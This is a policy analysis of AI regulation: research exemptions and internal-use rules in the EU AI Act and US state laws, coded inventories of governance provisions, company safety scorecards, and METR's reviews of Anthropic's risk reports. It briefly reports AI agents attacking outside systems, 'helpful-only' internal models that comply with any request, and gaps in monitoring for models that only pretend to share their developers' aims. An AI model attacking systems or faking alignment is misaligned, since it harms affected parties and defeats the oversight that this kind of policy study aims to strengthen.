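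The limit on real-world testing appears in Article 2(8) but not in Article 2(6). On a literal reading, scientists who built a persuasion bot solely for a study could therefore release it on a German forum without telling users that they were talking to a machine. They would be exempt from the whole Act, including its disclosure duty, though still subject to data protection law. Under the recital, which is not binding, research should follow recognised ethical standards.

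The exclusions also cause problems for researchers acting in good faith. AI researchers often publish a model with the paper describing it so that others can check the results. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing the model may end the exemption and make the researchers legally liable. In a notice reposted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission acknowledges requests for clearer guidance on both exclusions, particularly for pre-clinical research and product development.

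### Models in internal use

A developer's staff often have access to its most capable model before the public does. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate from early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. This matters for safety because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training runs. The public may therefore never see the version of a model that is most willing to answer questions about pathogens.

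Few laws mention internal use. Two that do are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws mainly on Kwon and Casper's comparison of these two laws with the EU's rules.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover internal use? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers with a link to New York | Disputed |
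| What the regulator receives | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | The same, plus a registration every two years | A general description of the developer's safety process |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on the type of incident |
| What the regulator can't readily see | Test data behind the summaries | Test data behind the summaries | Detailed report on a model that is not on the market |

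Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that staff assess in January and then retrain a little every day. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was big enough to report. California's law, unlike New York's, protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information besides the company's own summaries.

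In the EU, the dispute is over whether the AI Act covers internal use at all. Pistillo thinks it mostly does. The Act applies to AI systems put into service for the developer's "own use in the Union". It applies to general-purpose models only once they are on the market, but a recital treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff nearly always use a model as part of such a system, with a chat window or coding tools attached. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover simpler AI systems inside a company but not the most powerful ones.

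The best counter-argument comes from the same recital, which exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers an AI assistant that helps its engineers train the next model. The Commission could answer that this use is essential to a product, because the developer would have nothing to sell without the next model. Since both arguments depend on a recital, a court might have to decide.

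The developer might also call the assistant a research tool and rely on Article 2(6). To separate science from product development, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a system that makes the next product cheaper to train would not. Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. Even a project as large as the Large Hadron Collider can be pure science, and basic research may later end up in a product.

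On every reading, whether the Act applies depends partly on geography. If only staff in San Francisco use a model and nothing it produces reaches Europe, Pistillo's arguments don't bring it under the Act. If the developer later sells the model in the EU, its duties to assess risk also cover the development stage, but internal use may have ended by then.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. Many regulators may therefore have more authority over internal use than they have claimed, but they would still need to know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper give the example of a US bill from September 2025 that would let officials demand a model's code and weights (the numbers that training produces). Officials can't send a developer such a demand if they don't know its model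 exists.

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems, the Commission had to ask the two companies how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer has used.

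### How wide should a research exemption be?

There are good reasons not to regulate most AI research. The typical study uses a small model and endangers nobody. Published models let outsiders find errors that a company might miss or hide. Doctoral students can't afford compliance staff, and if publishing a model brought legal liability, university groups would probably publish less, while large companies could pay for lawyers and continue. Safety research would suffer too, since it sometimes requires building a model that misbehaves.

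These reasons support exempting small, careful projects, but not everything a company calls research. Before a model is released, a thief can steal it, an employee can misuse it, and, if it has access to the company's systems, it can do damage by itself. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear and drug regulators begin oversight well before anything reaches the public.

SB 53 avoids most of the conflict by applying its internal-use duties only to the largest developers, which exempts doctoral students. Size is a better criterion than the purpose of the work, which a company can describe as it likes. But a size threshold could miss a small model trained on biological data, which might be dangerous at a fraction of the cost. China's approach of a quick check for low-risk projects and a full one for the rest would catch more of these cases, but only if someone competent decides which projects are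 low-risk.

### Missing rules and weak enforcement

The clearest missing rule is in the United States, where no general law requires an ethics review when a company experiments on its users with its own money. The Common Rule also does not cover AI research that involves no human subjects but could endanger people. The evidence for both gaps is strong because the limits are in the text of the rule, and giving review boards more staff would not change them.

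In Switzerland, rules for ethics review existed, but the committee could not enforce them. The case shows that a university may have little more than a warning to use against researchers who ignore such a committee, though one case can't show how often researchers do so.

California has a rule for internal use, but it doesn't define "extensively", and the state has no independent way to check a developer's summaries. The state could add the definition in a sentence, but checking summaries would take technical staff and access to the models. The EU may not need a new law, because Commission guidance or a court ruling could settle whether the Act applies to internal use. Until then, a developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased model can't be sure whether it has to test that model for biological risks.

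## Counting provisions across countries: what coded inventories find

A close reading of one law shows where its duties stop, but not how many other countries have left the same gap. To find that out, researchers collect many laws and policy documents, sort the contents into fixed categories and count what falls into each. Four such coded inventories of AI rules were published or expanded in 2026. Their findings overlap on several gaps, and where they differ, it is often because the researchers counted differently.

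### How laws become numbers

An inventory starts with a corpus, the set of documents that researchers search. Schwab and colleagues studied how governments regulate general-purpose models built in other countries. They chose nineteen countries and territories plus the EU, leaving out any place whose developers had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada were borderline cases because of Mistral AI and Cohere, but the estimated computing power used by both companies was below the threshold. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained rules on risks specific to such models. By 30 July 2026 the team had found 101 qualifying documents.

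The MIT AI Risk Initiative used AGORA, an existing archive maintained by CSET. It holds laws, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues point to a lack of shared concepts for describing such documents. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues tested a way of classifying more than 950 of them. CSET announced in April 2026, in a publication also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, that the total had passed 1,000.

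*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) covers a much smaller set of 21 prominent laws, government frameworks, international declarations and company policies. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assesses 135 countries, with data from November 2023 to September 2025.

| Inventory | What it covers | Who assigned the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Schwab and colleagues | 101 documents from 20 jurisdictions | Five researchers, with a language model proposing most codes |
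| MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET | More than 1,000 documents, mostly American | A language model, with spot checks |
| Franklin | 21 documents, each scored on 29 risks | One author |
| Adams and colleagues | 135 countries | Researchers in each region |

The next step is to define categories precisely enough that two people would sort the same text the same way. Schwab and colleagues used four: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and monitoring for breaches), and reporting serious incidents. Each category has a criterion for inclusion. An evaluation rule, for example, must direct somebody to measure or check something and specify what that is. A duty to "conduct an annual audit" doesn't count if the text leaves out what the audit examines.

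A coder then works through each document. Suppose a ministry's guidance contains the sentence "Developers should test models for biological-weapons uplift before release." The coder would file it under evaluation, note that the duty falls on the developer, record "should" as a recommendation and the document as soft law, and mark the timing as before release. Schwab and colleagues normally made one record for each section of a document. Anthropic's Claude Opus proposed the codes for 471 of their 587 records, 98 of them from translated text, and a researcher checked every proposal against the original.

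Recording absences is harder, because a blank may mean that there is no rule or that nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues reported 205 confirmed absences, each described as a completed search of one jurisdiction for one of the four categories. But their summary table has only 92 cells, even with separate rows for places such as Dubai and New South Wales, and only 25 are empty. The 205 must be a count of something smaller, probably individual documents that lack a rule in one category. Quoting it as the number of missing national rules would overstate the gaps eightfold.

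Finally, researchers should check whether coders agree. Most boxes in an inventory of gaps are empty, so raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding is. If two people each marked 90 percent of the boxes "no rule" at random, they would still agree on about 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 91 percent would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is a kappa score of 0.5.

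None of the inventories offers strong evidence that its coding is reliable. Schwab and colleagues assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher and sent the results to outside experts, but published no agreement score. For the MIT project, CSET reports that the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Six documents are a small sample for an archive of a thousand. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the archive as it stood on 23 March 2026, describes a systematic validation as still under way.

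### How much of it is binding

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions, 85 of them (22 percent) in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. The UK has 12 and Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, though EU law binds two of them, France and Germany.

Coverage looks much better if any provision on a subject counts, binding or not. Sixteen of the twenty governments have at least one provision in three or more of the four categories, and eleven have at least one in all four. Those eleven include Japan and Kenya, which have no binding law in any category. Only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one provision in every category.

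(In the paper's conclusion the sixteen becomes fifteen. Taiwan probably accounts for the difference, because the summary table credits it with an evaluation rule while the text says it has none. Counting that rule puts Taiwan in three categories, and dropping it leaves two.)

Binding rules often don't cover the companies that build models. The UK has 44 provisions, one fewer than Australia, which has the most outside the EU. Only twelve of the UK's provisions are binding, and they are all in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing. None of them puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Fifteen of the twenty binding documents in the sample don't define the kind of AI they apply to. Definitions are more common in guidance and strategies, where it matters little to a company whether its product fits the definition.

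Adams and colleagues covered a broader range of policies, including workers' rights and AI in public services. Where a country in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) had an active policy on one of these subjects, it was binding in 22 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent in the Global North. The match with Schwab and colleagues' 22 percent is a coincidence, because theirs is a share of provisions on general-purpose AI, not of policy areas, in a sample that includes rich countries. Europe weighs heavily in both studies' totals. The EU's AI Act alone supplied about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries had gained since the first edition of the index.

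### Who has to test a model

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen jurisdictions, an average of 8.5 per jurisdiction.

| Evaluation and verification provisions | Number |
|---|---|
| In documents of any kind | 136 |
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law and requiring somebody to carry out an evaluation | 4 |
| In binding law and reaching the company that built the model | 2 |

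Two of the six binding provisions set up institutions without requiring them to evaluate anything. Of the four that do require an evaluation, one has the EU's AI Office check certain systems before sale, and another makes Brazil's courts audit impact assessments of their own AI. The other two are Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI Framework Act.

The Korean article conflicts with the paper's abstract, which says that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Schwab and colleagues don't explain the contradiction. A likely explanation is that Korea's duties fall on "AI business operators", which they describe as including both companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it. On this reading, the abstract would be too sweeping. A safer claim is that two of the twenty jurisdictions have a binding evaluation duty that can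 apply to model developers, but only the EU wrote its duty specifically for developers of general-purpose models. The count gives the two articles equal weight, although they may require very different amounts of testing.

Most of the other 130 provisions require little. Ninety of the 136 allow a company or agency to check its own model or system, and thirty allow an independent third party to do so; some allow either. In most cases the document names a type of test without defining a failing result. Only two provisions mention measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do, as the biological-weapons test at the start of this report does. One is in the EU's Code of Practice and the other is in a 2024 document from the UK's AI Security Institute, and neither is binding law.

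Banning models that can help people make pathogens might be an alternative to testing, but few of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found target what a model can do. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI, such as making sexual images of children, 13 ban a harmful outcome, and 24 ban a capability, which a regulator can check for before anyone comes to harm. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. These numbers may be too low, because the researchers excluded national security law.

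Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions do not specify how a breach would be detected. This omission is most common among outright bans (27 of 39). Many of these bans are in criminal codes or ethics charters, which depend on a victim or a witness to complain. Conditional bans more often belong to a licensing and inspection system that already has staff.

Rules on reporting are the least common. The team found 27 provisions on serious incidents, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are EU law and the third applies to AI in Brazil's courts. Few provisions cover near misses in any form, and no binding rule in the sample requires a company to report one. Every reporting duty covers only an organisation's own products or services. If the same fault caused minor harm in five companies' models, no authority would be responsible for combining the five reports.

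### Which risks get attention

The MIT project can compare risks in more detail, because the language model scored each document against 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 means it sets out measures in detail. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the documents most often cover security weaknesses and attacks, "governance failure", AI that is unreliable or not capable enough, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often cover the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluing of human work and culture, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

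"Governance failure" should come off the first list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model coded this category too unreliably for its high rank to be trusted. The category covers the danger that oversight itself breaks down, and a language model can easily confuse that with a law setting up an oversight board, because the two share much of the same vocabulary. The category ranked first of all 24 in the 2025 pilot, but the summary of that pilot on CSET's website doesn't include the warning.

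The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the model has a more general bias toward classifying risks as covered wherever a document uses the language of governance. Because this bias inflates coverage scores, low scores are more reliable than high ones, and the risks with low scores are probably neglected, at least in this archive.

Most of the archive's documents come from the United States, chiefly from the federal government, and many are proposals that never became law. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed only the 684 federal documents. They found that, for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it set out measures in any detail.

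They also compared this attention with a survey in which experts rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk, from 1 to 5. For every pair of sector and risk they put the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

(rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents

If experts rated banks 4 out of 5 for fraud, and 30 percent of the documents on fraud mentioned banks, the rating would become 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the difference would be 0.45. Finance and healthcare were rated highly vulnerable but received relatively little attention in the documents. Hung and colleagues caution that the score only ranks sectors against each other. Nearly all the differences are positive, because experts rated most sectors as fairly vulnerable and few documents mention many sectors at once. AGORA also usually leaves out general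 laws, and many of those already apply to banks and hospitals. The result is a reason to read banking and health law more closely, but it doesn't establish a gap there.

Franklin used different categories and scored each document's coverage of a risk from 0 to 3, with 0 meaning no mention, 1 a mention, 2 provisions, and 3 provisions with enforcement. Risks to do with controlling AI and keeping it aligned with human intentions scored highest, averaging 1.04, and economic risks scored lowest, at 0.30. Eleven of the 29 risks had almost no coverage in any of the 21 documents. The gaps included monitoring for models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and coordination between countries in an AI emergency.

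Adams and colleagues focus mainly on rights and social protection, using a standard drawn from human rights law and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Of the 135 countries, 106 have active policies to teach people about AI, but only 39 protect workers from its effects and only 28 have set up independent oversight bodies. Fewer than one in five require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, so a person whose benefits claim is rejected by software will usually have no register in which to look it up. Adams and colleagues also call AI's environmental footprint a blind spot.

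Whether governments look after safety and neglect people depends on what "safety" means. The safety topics that score well in the MIT data are mostly security and reliability, which matter for any software. When Schwab and colleagues looked at rules on assessing large-scale risks, they found 21 provisions that mention fundamental rights, but only 11 that mention weapons of mass destruction and 11 that mention loss of control over AI. Of the six weapons provisions that apply before release, five are in EU documents and the sixth is in a voluntary framework from Singapore. Outside the EU, these rules give less attention to the gravest safety risks than to rights.

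### Why the scores disagree

Franklin's headline result is an average of 0.64 out of 3, taken over 609 scores (21 documents times 29 risks). The same post also groups the 29 risks into eight categories and reports that 58 percent of the resulting cells score 0, 30 percent score 1, 10 percent score 2 and 2 percent score 3. Those shares imply a lower average:

(0.58 × 0) + (0.30 × 1) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.02 × 3) = 0.56

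The grouping probably explains the difference. A category's score for one document is an average of several risks, so it is usually a fraction, which Franklin must have rounded to a whole number to report the shares. If a document scores 1 on one risk in a category and 0 on three others, its category average is 0.25. Rounding to the nearest whole number would turn that into 0 and lose the one mention. The averages for the eight categories, which keep their fractions, have a mean of 0.63, almost the same as the headline figure. Franklin doesn't state the rounding rule, so this explanation is uncertain, but both figures could be right.

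Two other numbers in the post can't both be right. Franklin gives Anthropic's safety policy an average of 2.3 on alignment and control, but says elsewhere that no company document scores 3 on any risk, which would limit the average to 2. Either some company policies did score 3 or the averages are too high. This matters because one of Franklin's main conclusions is that company policies outdo the EU's AI Act, which averages 1.3 in the same category, on frontier risks.

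The bigger weakness is that one person chose the documents, the list of risks and the scale, and then did the scoring. Franklin published the scores with the reasoning behind them and invited corrections, which helps, but the choice of documents still shapes the result. The 21 documents include the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which cover little except dangerous capabilities and so raise the scores for alignment and security. Replacing them with three labour laws would raise the economic score even though regulation itself had not changed. Averaging the scores also treats the steps on the scale as equal, so moving from silence to a passing mention counts as much as moving from voluntary provisions to enforced ones, which few regulators would accept.

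Adams and colleagues' average of about 35 out of 100 needs similar care. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lists the 38 indicators behind it. Seventeen concern AI policy, but fifteen describe background conditions, such as the rule of law, the price of digital devices and the share of low-carbon energy. A poor country can pass a good AI law and still score badly because digital devices are expensive there. The background conditions do affect whether people can use their rights, but including them makes the total a poor measure of what a legislature still has to do.

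Other indexes measure different things, despite their similar names. Adeleke and colleagues describe Oxford Insights' index as measuring how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund's index covers how prepared countries are to adopt AI across the economy, and Tortoise Media's covers national capacity in AI, including investment. A country could rank first on all three and still have hardly any rules to protect the public.

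Rankings of this sort predict little about regulation. Schwab and colleagues gave each of the nineteen countries and territories one score combining measures of economic weight, military strength, computing infrastructure, diplomacy, democratic institutions and participation in AI summits. France ranked first but has no binding law of its own on general-purpose AI, while Brazil ranked twelfth and has more such law than any other country in the sample.

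Two inventories give very different pictures of Peru. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI projects, writes in a foreword to the Adams and colleagues report that Peru has one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. Schwab and colleagues' table lists only prohibitions for Peru. These accounts can both be true because Schwab and colleagues counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its specific risks, and a law on AI in general may not qualify. They excluded the Council of Europe's AI convention for the same reason. Whether Peru has a gap therefore depends on whether the benchmark is protection from AI in general or control of the most capable models.

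### Findings that survive a change of method

Three studies using different documents and different scales all found that enforceable rules are scarce, which justifies more confidence in the finding. Schwab and colleagues found that 78 percent of provisions lack binding force, Franklin found enforcement in 2 percent of cells, and Adams and colleagues found mostly non-binding policies in the Global South. The percentages measure different things, so they should not be averaged.

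There is also good evidence of a gap in the coverage of economic and environmental harms. Economic harms rank near the bottom for coverage in both the mostly American archive and Franklin's hand-picked set, and environmental harm ranks near the bottom in the archive. The global index shows weak protection for workers and little attention to AI's environmental footprint. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample with a binding environmental duty specific to AI. Older laws, such as minimum wages and pollution limits, may fill some of this gap, but these inventories mostly leave them out.

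There is also fairly good evidence that rules address the use of AI more often than its development. Schwab and colleagues counted almost four times as many bans on uses as on capabilities. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that risks come up most often in the AGORA documents at deployment and operation, and less often when developers collect and process data. The two studies used different corpora, but both relied partly on Anthropic's models to read the texts, so they could share some errors.

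Other results depend heavily on the method. "Governance failure" ranked high because of a classifier error. Company policies look stronger than the AI Act on Franklin's scale, which gives a detailed promise two points out of three even if the company can withdraw it. Schwab and colleagues' partly European categories contribute to the EU's lead in their table. To test one of their choices, they removed the twelve documents that qualified only because they defined generative AI, and duties still fell mainly on users and platforms.

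### Why a count measures neither quality nor effect

The number of provisions depends partly on how lawyers divide a text. Because Schwab and colleagues made one record per section, a ministry that spread a single recommendation over five sections could add five records, while a legislature that banned the same conduct in one sentence would add one. They acknowledge this and treat the counts as a sign of where governments have written a lot. The counts also don't measure how well a duty is drafted. A rule to "evaluate models appropriately" and a rule that prescribes a test, a pass mark and an independent tester would each add one record.

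Legal form is an imperfect guide to what companies do. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding law, yet an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. Chile's consumer agency only recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI, but after some resistance from industry, chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now do. Marking all three countries' guidance as non-binding is legally accurate but understates the pressure on companies to follow it.

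The opposite error is to assume that an official policy is operating. Adams and colleagues looked for signs of implementation and found them in 55 percent of the cases where a policy was active, and in 45 percent in the Global South. This is the best evidence in any of the four inventories that governments often don't implement their policies. Signs such as a budget or a responsible office show only that a government has begun to act, not that fewer job applicants faced discrimination or that a dangerous model stayed off the market.

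The data behind those figures also stop in September 2025, before Korea's law took effect and before the EU could fine model developers. Schwab and colleagues searched more recently but interviewed experts on only three of their twenty jurisdictions. They can't say how many other governments get what they want from companies without binding law, or how many binding laws companies ignore.

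## Checking what companies do against what they promised

A company that publishes a policy of testing its models for biological risks may still run the tests badly or fail to act on a bad result. Outsiders checking for this have mostly graded companies on their published documents, and in one case spent weeks studying a developer's internal data.

### How a scorecard works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers from the United States, China and Europe. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Its staff gathered policies, model documentation, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas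 they knew best. The institute turned the letters into numbers (a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0), averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
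| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's drop means very little. The company missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by two hundredths of a point, and one sentence in the results section still lists its grade as a C+. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, between editions. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

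xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is larger but hard to interpret. Reviewers criticised the company over the sexual images that Grok produced, but xAI had also stopped answering the survey. Five companies answered it this time, and they took the top five places. Perhaps careful companies are also the ones that reply. It may equally be that a company with nothing on file gets a bad grade whatever it does in private, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

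A company can earn marks on some indicators just by signing a statement or answering a survey. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. A developer that tests thoroughly but disagrees with the institute's politics would lose marks in this area.

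### Disclosing a practice and carrying it out

The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The grades are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do, except where lawsuits, leaks or benchmark tests supply independent information. For example, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

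Companies' admissions and omissions are more reliable than their boasts, because companies have little reason to invent them. The strongest version of the biological test is a trial measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous, and the institute found that no company had run one on its current flagship model. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how outside testing related to internal use. It said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use by staff, by which time any harm from internal use could already have happened.

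Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the problem by measuring only disclosure. Its researchers check 100 items, such as whether a company describes its training data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's.

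Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI notes that neither xAI nor Midjourney shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

Part of the fall comes from a change in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Scores had previously been rising, and the eight developers in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average between 2023 and 2024. Publicity can evidently persuade companies to disclose more, but it doesn't require them to disclose as much about their next model.

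### The G7 reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Organisations answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms.

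Asking companies the same questions makes them easier to compare, and published answers give journalists and former employees something to contradict. But the reports are weak evidence of what companies do. Organisations choose whether to take part, so the least careful ones can stay away, and nobody checks the answers against what happens inside the company. If a developer writes that it tests for biological risks, readers can't tell from the report whether it does. The Future of Life Institute credits companies for submitting a report, which indicates openness but isn't evidence of safety.

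### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, has come closest to checking conduct directly. It began with the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on the danger of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A scorecard that records only whether a company published a risk report would not have revealed this error.

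A later review covered misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, but if it had vetoed publication, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

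Anthropic then offered METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

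METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because when a model helps build its successor, people have less time to notice a problem and respond. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

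| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks moves the result more, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors more important a year earlier. In informal polls, Anthropic's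 staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure isn't comparable with the table, since researchers who write code faster still have to wait for a training run to finish.

### What Anthropic had told the public

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. METR read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic conceded the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have pictured a smaller number, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

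The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have prompted the statement, but the timing alone doesn't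 establish that.

### The redacted evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This time the terms allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and which findings depended on them. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The benchmark figures that remain public fit anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so the case for an acceleration of "about twice" rests partly on material that outsiders can't examine.

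On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

Anthropic's reason has some force. If the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it would help rivals accelerate too, which would increase the danger that METR was studying. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a regulator with a legal duty of secrecy could still read it without passing it to competitors. Because California's and the EU's rules on internal use are limited, no regulator clearly has both the right and the means to do this now. Mowshowitz supports the journalist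 Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least make the request legally binding.

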